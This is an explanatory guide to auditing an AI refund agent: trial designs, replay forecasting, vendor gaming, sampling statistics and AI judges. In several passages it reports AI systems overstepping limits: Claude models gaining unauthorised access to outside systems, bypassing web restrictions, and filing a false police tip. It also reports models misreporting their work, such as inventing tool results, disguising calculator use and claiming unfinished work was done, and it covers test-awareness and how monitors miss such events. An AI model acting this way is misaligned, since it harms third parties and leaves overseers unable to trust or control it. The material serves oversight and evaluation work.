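- The agent drafts each decision and a person approves it. People can slip into approving drafts without reading them, so the retailer occasionally inserts a draft that it knows to be wrong.
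- The agent decides alone on refunds under $50, and the payment system blocks anything larger. Staff handle the rest.
- A random 10% of customers get the agent for all their requests, while the others get staff.
- The agent serves everyone, once the retailer has practised switching it off and returning the work to staff.

Google Cloud's *CCAI Platform conversational agent A/B testing* describes a contact-centre software feature for the third stage, and also suggests 10% as an example. The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to either the agent or an employee. Otherwise, a customer who was dissatisfied with the agent might reach an employee the next day, making it hard to separate the employee's success from the agent's failure.

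Ten per cent of the retailer's traffic is 4,000 conversations a month. If the agent's true resolution rate is 80%, the rate measured over a month should fall within about 1.2 percentage points of that 95% of the time. The retailer could easily tell an agent that resolves 80% of conversations from one that resolves 75%. It can also compare complaints, repeat contacts and staff hours between the two groups.

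The retailer also needs rules for when to stop the agent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which deals with software for clinical and research use, recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. The retailer might stop the agent if a single refund goes to the wrong person, or if more than 3% of a week's refund decisions are wrong. Without such a rule, a manager who has already announced the project's success may find reasons to continue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training software by trial and error, recommends delaying full deployment until the operator has tested its monitoring and its process for returning to the old system.

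### Replaying past conversations: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The retailer can't run a long trial every time the vendor changes the agent's model. A quicker check is replay, in which the retailer gives the new version past conversations and sees what it would have done.

OpenAI has tested how well replay predicts a model's behaviour after release. It calls its method Deployment Simulation and summarised it in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, while AI judges count the known kinds, and these counts serve as the forecast. After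 release, the same judges examine real traffic to check the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. A retailer's agent would normally fall into one of the excluded groups.

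For GPT-5.4, the team publicly recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. These included sexual content, inventing a tool's results, and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Across all the releases studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. One of the largest errors was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while presenting this as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

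The method was best at predicting large changes. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. But the results did not support the team's main hypothesis, that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, with no overall advantage.

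The team preregistered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved its method and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later it found two mistakes in the comparison figures, and correcting them made its own method look less good. Because the plan was on record, readers can see what changed and when. The retailer should keep the same kind of record of its criteria and any changes to them.

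Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. When the team compared GPT-5.4's replayed replies on older and newer conversations, the results differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Misbehaviour rates varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they did when a new model arrived. The retailer should therefore replay its most recent conversations, since a comparison between a week in July and a week in December might mostly reflect the effects of Christmas.

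OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A small buyer can measure only behaviour that is much more common. If the retailer replays 2,000 refund decisions, it has a 37% chance of never seeing an error that occurs on average once in 2,000 decisions, although that error would happen about four times a month. It therefore needs tests aimed at rare, expensive failures.

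Replay has an advantage over artificial tests because it gives a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. A shadow deployment should share this advantage if its stand-in tools behave plausibly.

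Tools are the hardest part of replaying an agent's work. OpenAI took about 120,000 trajectories from its own employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, and used a second language model to simulate the tools' replies. It gave that model the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. OpenAI then used another model as a judge, showing it a real and a simulated continuation side by side and asking it to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of this help, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When it had all of the help, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. However, the team had refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might be better at telling the two apart.

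In place of saved code, the retailer needs a copy of each order record as it stood when the customer wrote. If the agent reads today's record during the replay, it may see that staff have already paid the refund, which gives away the answer.

OpenAI used replay again for its GPT-5.5 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, estimating rates of disallowed content from a sample that resembles real traffic.

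### Can outsiders do the same with public conversations?

Outside researchers can't normally get a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests how much this matters by repeating the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in private traffic.

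The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three. Across three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat result is good given that its conversations are two or three years old and many are very short. When the judge could not see the models' private reasoning, which a company would hide from most outsiders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

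The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories of agent-related behaviour than for the rest. These categories, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work was complete, are the ones that matter most to the retailer. The errors were probably larger because WildChat contains little of the tool use and multi-step work in which such failures occur.

Public chats can therefore help an outsider compare how models behave in ordinary conversation, including models from different companies, but they are poor evidence that an agent can be trusted to issue refunds. An auditor of the retailer's agent would need the retailer's own conversations and order records, which the retailer can share under a confidentiality agreement without the vendor's help. A regulator or academic without a company willing to share such records has much less data to use, at least until someone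 publishes a large, recent collection of agent trajectories.

### How a vendor could game the trial

A vendor could have people correct the agent's proposals before they reach the retailer. This is easier in a shadow run than in live service because no customer is waiting. The retailer can require each proposal within a minute of the request, at any hour, and occasionally send a large batch of old cases mixed in with the new ones. If a person needs three minutes per decision, 2,000 decisions in an hour would take 100 people. The retailer should also compare accuracy during these batches with accuracy at quiet times, since a vendor might send the agent's proposals uncorrected when its staff can't keep up.

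The vendor could also run the trial on an expensive model and switch to a cheaper one after the contract is signed. To guard against this, the vendor records the model, instructions, tools and settings before the trial, and the contract requires that this frozen version go live. If the vendor changes anything, the new version has to pass a replay of saved cases, and a major change also requires another shadow run. The retailer will still need technical checks to detect any change the vendor doesn't admit.

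Some tuning is legitimate, because the trial is supposed to reveal problems that the vendor can fix. But if the vendor fixes the 30 errors from the first week and the retailer then scores the same cases again, the agent may do well simply because the vendor has seen the answers. The retailer should hold back a second week of cases and count only the agent's score on those. The vendor uses the first week's results to improve the agent, then freezes it, and does not see the staff's decisions or the reviewers' judgements for the second week until the scoring is final. Kwong and colleagues did something similar with their kidney software, repairing it on the first group of new patients and then testing it on another group, where it scored 0.91.

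Finally, the vendor may ask to discard cases as "integration errors", blaming a slow connection or a badly formatted record. Suppose the agent makes 40 errors in 2,000 decisions, and the vendor removes 100 cases that happen to contain 25 of them. That leaves 15 errors in 1,900 decisions, or 0.8%, and the agent passes. Some exclusions are fair, such as an hour when the retailer's own order system was down. *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit*, a study of a laboratory test for brain tumours, left failed runs out when calculating how often the test agreed with other methods, but reported the failure rate across all samples. The retailer should likewise ask for both figures, and the agreed reviewer should rule on each exclusion without knowing whether the agent's decision was right. A timeout still counts as a failure unless the retailer's own systems caused the delay.

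## Sampling production records

A trial tests the agent before release. Once the agent serves everyone, its customers, instructions and underlying model can all change, and no employee makes the same decisions in parallel. Checking all 8,000 monthly refund decisions by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 667 hours, or roughly four full-time jobs. The retailer can instead grade a few hundred randomly chosen decisions and estimate an upper limit on the error rate for the whole month.

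### The procedure

1. When the month ends, the retailer fixes the sampling frame, the complete list of records from which it will draw. For the refund claim, this is every refund decision the agent made, including refusals, after a check against the payment ledger for missing records.
2. Software draws decisions from the numbered list at random, so that each has a known chance of selection.
3. Graders work out the right refund from the facts and the returns policy, and only then see what the agent decided. They don't know whether the customer complained or how the vendor classified the case.
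4. The retailer calculates the error rate and its upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the sample.
5. It applies a decision rule that both sides wrote down before the month began.

Graders also miss some errors. The retailer can estimate how many by mixing 20 decisions it knows are wrong into the sample. If the graders catch 16, they probably miss about a fifth of the agent's errors as well, so a measured error rate of 0.8% suggests a true rate of about 1%.

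The resolution claim needs less grading because software can count handovers to staff and repeat contacts across all 40,000 conversations. Graders then need to sample only the conversations where the customer just stopped replying.

### How many decisions to grade

Suppose the graders check n decisions and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

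(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. A sample of 100 decisions with no errors therefore supports a claim that under 3% are wrong. Supporting a claim of under 1% requires 299 decisions with no errors, by the exact calculation.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent that gets 1% or more of its decisions wrong would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the vendor's claim is 95% likely to be true.

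To allow one error, the retailer adds the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none and finds the sample size at which the total falls to 5%. That sample size is 473 decisions, or 628 if the retailer allows two errors. The table shows how much grading time each test takes and how often an honest vendor would pass if its agent got only 0.5% of decisions wrong.

| Decisions graded | Errors allowed | Hours of grading | Chance that a 0.5% agent passes |
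|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 25 | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 39 | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 52 | 39% |
| 1,950 | 12 | 163 | 81% |

An agent with only half the permitted error rate would still fail the smallest test 78% of the time, because it would make 1.5 errors on average in 299 decisions. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time would pass any of these tests less than 0.3% of the time. A vendor that understands these odds will reasonably refuse to let its whole fee depend on 299 decisions.

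A rule with a middle band is fairer. With 628 decisions, the two sides might agree on the following:

- Up to two errors support the claim.
- Twelve or more count as a breach, because an agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% would do that badly less than 3% of the time.
- Anything from three to 11 leaves the question open. The agent keeps its current spending limits, and the retailer draws a fresh sample next month.

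Without the middle band, both sides could claim that five errors in 628 supported their position. The vendor would call the 0.8% error rate a pass, but the upper bound is about 1.7%.

All of this depends on drawing the decisions at random. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) distinguish what graded cases establish by themselves from what random selection adds. If the retailer grades 299 decisions and all are right, it is still logically possible that the other 7,701 are all wrong. Random selection makes that extremely unlikely, but the retailer doesn't have this protection if the vendor picked the 299.

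### Sampling large refunds more heavily

The retailer can lose the most money on large refunds, but if they make up a tenth of all decisions, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 30 of them. To include more, the retailer can divide the decisions into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each.

Suppose 7,200 of the month's decisions concern small refunds and 800 concern large ones. Graders check 300 of each, and find three errors among the small and 12 among the large. The error rates are 1% and 4%. To get the overall rate, the retailer weights each group by its real size:

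(7,200 × 1% + 800 × 4%) / 8,000 = (72 + 32) / 8,000 = 1.3%

Pooling the two samples without weighting them overstates the agent's error rate. It gives 15 errors in 600, or 2.5%, but large refunds make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the agent's work.

Choi and colleagues give the formula for the uncertainty of a weighted estimate. For each group, W is its share of all decisions, N its size, n the number graded and s² the variance of the results (close to r(1 − r) for an error rate r). The variance of the estimate is the sum over the groups of:

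W² × (1 − n/N) × s²/n

Here the standard error, the square root of that sum, is about 0.5 percentage points. The estimate of 1.3% is above the vendor's limit, but the true rate could easily be on either side of 1%. The standard error is itself approximate, because the sample contained only three errors among the small refunds.

How to divide the grading between small and large refunds depends on what the retailer wants to know. If it graded 540 small refunds and 60 large ones, in proportion to their numbers, the standard error of the overall rate would fall slightly, to 0.44 points, but the standard error for large refunds alone would rise from 0.9 points to 2.4. A retailer that mainly fears expensive mistakes should accept the slightly larger standard error on the overall rate.

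How the grading is divided among groups matters more when some groups are tiny. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of AI models on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 graded answers, the typical error in estimating the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 4.56 percentage points when the same number was graded from each group, and 2.46 when answers were graded in proportion to group size. Many of the models were overconfident, but this did not bias the estimates because the audits used confidence only to group the answers.

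The retailer could sort refund decisions by the agent's stated confidence in the same way. It would still have to grade some of the confident ones, since an overconfident agent gets some of those wrong too. Refund decisions are also less clear-cut than multiple-choice questions, so graders will sometimes disagree about the right answer.

### Grading the whole trajectory

A grader who sees only the final action may miss a policy violation. For example, an instruction to refund $180 to the original card looks the same whether or not a manager gave the required approval.

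*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in four weeks of records from a marketing agent in use at an online retailer. The agent wrote promotional copy, read customer data, and prepared and sent email campaigns. Judged by outcomes, it looked good, with a task success rate of 92% and an outcome violation rate of 8%.

The audit then used a language model to reconstruct what had happened before each final action, such as what information had gone into a draft, where the draft was being sent and whether anyone had approved it. In one case, the agent synchronised a campaign draft with an outside marketing platform, which is a routine step, but the draft contained internal pricing information. The researchers replayed each flagged action in an isolated copy of the system and counted it only if the replay broke a policy.

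On this stricter test, 61% of the risky trajectories still ended in an action that would have broken policy. This figure covers only the risky trajectories, not all of the agent's work. The audit also looked at proposed actions that had not yet done any harm, such as an unsent draft. Reading the earlier steps raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points compared with reading the final action alone.

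The gap was even wider in the researchers' benchmark, where a checker given only the final action caught 9 of 100 violations, and one that reconstructed the earlier steps caught 96. Part of the difference is due to the researchers writing those cases so that the final action would look harmless. The records from the working agent are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, although they come from one company.

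The retailer's graders should therefore read the full trajectory of each sampled decision. They should also keep a separate count of near misses, such as a refund to a stranger that the payment system blocked. A near miss isn't a wrong refund under the contract, but the same action may cause one when somebody changes the payment settings.

### Errors that come in bursts

An agent's errors often share a cause. Suppose someone uploads an out-of-date returns policy, and the agent makes 400 wrong decisions in one day before anyone notices. A random sample of 299 decisions from the whole month would almost certainly include some of those errors.

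But a retailer might save effort by picking three days at random and reading every decision from those days. In a 30-day month, it would miss the bad day 90% of the time and conclude that the agent was nearly perfect.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, the factor by which sampling in batches inflates the variance:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions in each batch, and ρ measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the retailer grades ten batches of 30 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 decisions provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. If none contains an error, the upper bound is roughly 3.9%, not 1%. Drawing individual decisions from the complete list avoids the problem and is as easy for software as picking a day.

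Even a perfect sample describes only the month it came from. If errors mostly follow software updates and the vendor makes one update a month, a year of samples covers thousands of decisions but only 12 updates. Finding no errors in October is therefore weak evidence about a version the vendor installs on 1 November. The retailer should calculate separate figures for each version and grade more decisions in the days after an update.

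Customers can also cause bursts of errors. If one person finds a phrase that triggers a refund and uses it 40 times, graders may see only one of the 40 and record it as an ordinary error. When graders find a mistake, they should search the full log for others involving the same customer or wording.

### Checking more than once

The sample sizes in the table assume that the retailer checks the result only once. Suppose it grades 299 decisions and finds an error. The vendor suggests continuing to 473, where one error is acceptable, and then to 628 if a second error turns up. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass any one of these tests no more than 5% of the time, but with three chances it passes about 9% of the time.

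Repeated monthly tests create a similar problem. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 46% chance of passing the 299-decision test at least once in a year. Its vendor could then advertise the month in which independent graders found no errors. A buyer who sees this claim should ask for the results of the other 11 months.

Sequential methods let the retailer look as often as it likes without raising the risk of a false pass. One of them keeps a running score that compares two explanations of the results, a true error rate of 0.5% and one of 1%:

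- The score starts at 1.
- Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005.
- Each wrong decision multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, which halves it.
- The retailer accepts the claim if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true error rate is 1%, these gains and losses balance, and the expected score stays at 1. If the rate is higher, the expected score falls. A score that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the risk of a false pass is at most 5%, even if the retailer checks every afternoon.

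This flexibility requires extra grading. An agent that makes no mistakes needs 595 correct decisions to pass, about twice as many as in the one-off test. Each error adds about 138 decisions to that requirement. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would need about 1,940 graded decisions on average, which is close to the largest sample in the table. Grading 20 decisions a day, this would take a little over three months.

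The method assumes that graders draw the decisions at random and score every one they draw. It also has to start over with each new version of the agent, because a good score for the old version doesn't show how well the new one performs.

### Searching for rare, severe acts

Random samples, like small replays, often miss rare events. If the agent sends money to the wrong person four times a month, a sample of 299 decisions has about a 14% chance of including any of those errors. To raise that chance to 95%, the graders would have to read about 4,200 decisions, more than half of the total.

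The retailer therefore needs a targeted search as well, in which software goes through every record looking for signs of specific trouble. It might flag:

- a refund to an account that didn't pay for the order;
- refunds that add up to more than the order was worth;
- several refunds just below the agent's spending limit;
- any further attempt after the payment system has blocked an action;
- a change to a customer's contact or payment details shortly before a refund;
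- any message or form sent to a website that isn't on an approved list.

A person then reads every flagged record. These results can't count toward the overall error rate, because the records were chosen for looking suspicious. If ten of 40 flagged refunds prove wrong, the retailer has ten errors to correct, but it can't conclude that 25% of all refunds are wrong.

Anthropic's searches of its own records show how rare such events can be and how a search can miss them. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In September, Anthropic explained that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed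 these in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so a random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of those runs.

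The original mistake was in choosing which records to search, not in how closely anyone read them. The retailer could make the same mistake by searching only conversations labelled "refund" when the agent can also issue store credit.

Anthropic later found milder cases in its search and published them on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

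On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

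Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when the company told them on 7 October. The police then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

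A search only for breaches of the written instructions might have missed the tip, because filling in a form did not break any of them outright. The retailer should therefore list every kind of action its agent can take outside the conversation, then look at unusual examples of each. It should also run the search daily, because the bank may be able to stop a payment to a stranger on the same day but probably not 72 days later.

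Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed, or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Claude did these things. Anthropic could have estimated this from a random sample of runs. The cases also came from Anthropic's own testing and internal use, whereas customers' agents work under different instructions and restrictions.

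### Keeping the vendor from shaping the sample

A vendor can most easily improve its result by filtering the list of records before the sample is drawn, for example by removing failed cases as "duplicates and test traffic". This has the same effect as discarding "integration errors" from a shadow trial, and random sampling from the remaining records will not reveal it. The retailer should start from the unfiltered list, apply any exclusions itself, and grade a random sample of the records it excluded.

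Advance notice is almost as useful to a vendor. If the vendor knows that the retailer will audit the second week of March, it can run a better model that week or have staff watch over the agent. The retailer can avoid this by making every week eligible and using its contractual right to choose the records after the month ends.

A vendor may also offer its own cases, such as 300 annotated conversations that show the agent at its best. These can help graders understand how the agent works, but graders can't use them to estimate its error rate.

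After grading, the vendor may try to reclassify failures. Suppose graders find six errors in 628 decisions, which puts the result in the middle band. The vendor might argue that four of them were "policy ambiguities", which would leave two and let the agent pass. Some of these objections may be correct. But if the agreed reviewer rechecks only decisions graded as wrong, the error rate can only go down. The reviewer should therefore also recheck a random batch of decisions graded as right, without knowing how each decision was graded, and the retailer should record both the original and the revised count.

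The draw also needs protection from manipulation. A computer draws a random sample by starting from a number called a seed, and the same list and seed always produce the same sample. If the agent's true error rate is 1.5%, about one seed in 92 gives a sample of 299 with no errors. A vendor that knows which decisions are wrong and can choose the seed could try 500 seeds in moments, with a 99.6% chance of finding an error-free sample. An auditor would probably not notice, because the published seed would look like any other number and rerunning the draw would produce the same sample.

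Letting the vendor see the seed before it finalises the list is just as bad. It could work out that the program will select, say, records 17, 46 and 102, and put easy cases in those positions. The vendor should therefore commit to the list before anyone knows the seed:

1. At the end of the month, the vendor sends the retailer a numbered list of all the decisions, with the fingerprint, or hash, of each full record.
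2. The retailer compares the list with its own ledger and conversation records. Both sides settle any exclusions.
3. They take the seed from a source that neither controls and that they named in advance, such as the winning numbers in the next national lottery draw.
4. Both run the same sampling program, which they also chose in advance, and check that they get the same record numbers.
5. The vendor hands over those records, and the retailer checks each against its fingerprint.

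The outside seed also protects the vendor, because a retailer hoping for a discount could otherwise try seeds until it found an unusually bad sample. A retailer that receives every trajectory during the month already has most of the protection the full procedure offers. The procedure is more useful when the vendor keeps the records, or when an auditor has to convince other buyers who can't see them.

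The fingerprints stop the vendor from correcting a record after learning that graders will read it. If a selected record is missing or no longer matches its fingerprint, the retailer counts that decision as wrong and doesn't draw a replacement.

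## Using an AI judge to check more records than people can read

If people read a random sample of 628 out of 8,000 refund decisions, 7,372 go unread. An AI judge can read all 8,000 for a few cents each. But the judge also makes mistakes, and when the agent is usually right, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the agent's errors.

### Setting up the judge

The retailer gives the judge the returns policy, the full trajectory, and the order and payment records as they stood at the time. The judge works out the correct refund, compares it with the agent's decision, and gives a verdict and the policy rule it applied. If a record is missing, the judge should answer "can't tell" and pass the case to a person.

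The retailer should check whether the decision was right, not whether the customer seemed happy. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had a panel of three people rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations. Of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed at the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of all 150. An AI judge that read only the chat did little better. When the researchers also showed a judge the tool calls and told it to grade policy compliance and whether the problem was solved, 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all those it graded.

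If a vendor says that its judge "agrees with human reviewers", the retailer should ask who graded the comparison cases and what question they answered. The judges in the Amazon team's study agreed closely with people, but the question was about satisfaction. Agreement can also depend on who the reviewers are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of experts and crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. For refunds, the reviewers should be people who know the returns policy.

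### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe how well the judge finds wrong refund decisions:

- its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags;
- its false-positive rate is the share of right decisions that it flags by mistake.

The flagged decisions are a mixture of the two kinds:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the agent's true error rate:

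true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge flags 320 of the month's decisions, or 4%, and has a sensitivity of 80%. The table shows how much the answer depends on the judge's false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True error rate | Wrong decisions | Real errors among the 320 flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | (4 − 3) / (80 − 3) = 1.3% | 104 | 83 | 237 |
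| 2% | (4 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 2.6% | 205 | 164 | 156 |

A difference of one percentage point in the false-positive rate doubles the estimated number of wrong decisions. If wrong decisions were common, say 30% of the total, the same difference would hardly matter. When they are rare, the retailer has to know the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a point, and it can learn this only by having people grade the same decisions as the judge.

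That takes a lot of grading. If the judge wrongly flags 15 of 500 decisions that people have confirmed as right, its measured false-positive rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%. Putting those values into the formula gives a true error rate for the agent anywhere between zero and 2.8%, and the upper end is nearly three times what the contract allows.

The formula is standard for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels. A vendor that reports a corrected error rate without such an interval may be leaving out the largest source of uncertainty.

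### When people alone are the better use of the budget

The retailer could instead spend the same human hours grading a random sample of decisions without the judge. Choi and colleagues derived a formula for comparing the two approaches. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate, and an agent that is wrong 1.3% of the time, measuring the judge's error rates takes about four times as many human labels as grading the agent directly to the same precision. The judge would save labels only if its false-positive rate were below about 0.7%. Even this comparison favours the judge, because it leaves out the cost of judge calls and the work of finding enough wrong decisions to measure sensitivity.

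The researchers also tested 56 pairings of a judge with another model on multiple-choice questions. Only six pairings reduced the number of human labels needed, and none did on a second set of questions that included images. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. A judge that never flags anything would be useless, but it would be 99% accurate on an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. Running the judge on more records doesn't help either, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

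### Combining judge and human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge differently. People grade a random sample, the judge grades everything, and the retailer uses the judge's verdicts to adjust for the luck of the draw:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + w × (judge's flagged rate overall − judge's flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose people grade 600 of the month's 8,000 decisions and find nine wrong, or 1.5%. The judge flagged 5% of those 600 but only 4% of all 8,000, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of bad decisions than the full month. To correct for this, the estimate is lowered by that one-point difference multiplied by a weight, w. The original method uses a weight of 1, which gives 0.5%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight according to how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. For the judge with 3% false positives,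 the best weight is about 0.26, which gives 1.24%.

Because the sample is random, a fixed weight gives an estimate that is right on average even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge can make the estimate less precise. At the rates assumed here, a weight of 1 would make the confidence interval about 57% wider than if the retailer ignored the judge, while the best weight would make it about 10% narrower.

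A very small sample makes it hard to choose the weight well. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the human labels to set plausible limits on the judge's error rates, then estimating those rates and the agent's failure rate together. This method accepts a small bias to get a steadier estimate. The paper reports average squared errors up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, or 30% lower when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The improvement is useful, but people still have to grade a random sample.

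### Letting the judge choose what people read

The judge is more useful for sorting records. In the first row of the table, people who read all 320 flagged decisions would find 83 real errors. The contract allows fewer than 80, so the retailer would disprove the claim with about 27 hours of reading, without knowing either of the judge's error rates.

To support the claim, people also have to read some of the decisions that the judge didn't flag. Suppose the agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, or 40 times a month. The judge flags 271 decisions, and people find 32 errors among them. The claim is then true unless at least 48 more errors remain among the 7,729 decisions the judge didn't flag. If there were that many, a random sample of 481 of those decisions would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors, so finding none supports the claim.

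This takes 752 readings, or about 63 hours, and the agent has a 61% chance of passing. A random audit without the judge would need about 1,180 readings to give it the same chance. If the judge caught only 20% of errors, the advantage would disappear. The agent would have a 27% chance of passing after 568 readings, compared with 32% after 473 readings chosen at random. A poor judge wastes the graders' time but can't raise the risk of a false pass above 5%, because people still check a random sample of the records it didn't flag.

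*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends a similar division of labour, in which the judge rates everything and people rate a subsample. The paper shows that a study is more efficient if people concentrate on the kinds of case where the judge's ratings are least predictive.

### Fresh labels for every version

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused when developers replace one version of an agent with another. The main experiment used 35 coding agents, including 20 pairs of successive versions, on 250 software problems. Three judges read each proposed fix, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the projects' tests. Li also had four judges grade two customer-service agents on 155 simulated airline and retail tasks, where the final state of a database showed whether the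 agent had succeeded.

The judges' error rates depended heavily on which agent they were grading. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's, and all three judges accepted a larger share of failed fixes from stronger agents. Faulty tests may explain some of these apparent mistakes, but probably not the difference between strong and weak agents. When another model reviewed failed fixes that most judges had accepted, its verdict differed from the test result in 23% of cases, at about the same rate for weak agents as for strong ones.

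Because of these errors, the judges' verdicts gave false confidence about upgrades. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference between two versions about 95% of the time. Intervals based only on the judges' verdicts did so in 80% of the coding comparisons, 75% of the airline comparisons and 50% of the retail ones. Li also simulated audits that checked the true outcomes of 80 randomly chosen coding tasks for both versions. Intervals that combined these outcomes with the judge's verdicts contained the true difference about 94% of the time, but were only about 5% narrower than intervals based on the audited outcomes alone.

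Reusing the old version's error rates made the results less accurate, raising the average error in the coding comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction formula divides by the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, so when that gap is small, a slight change in the judge's behaviour produces a large change in the result.

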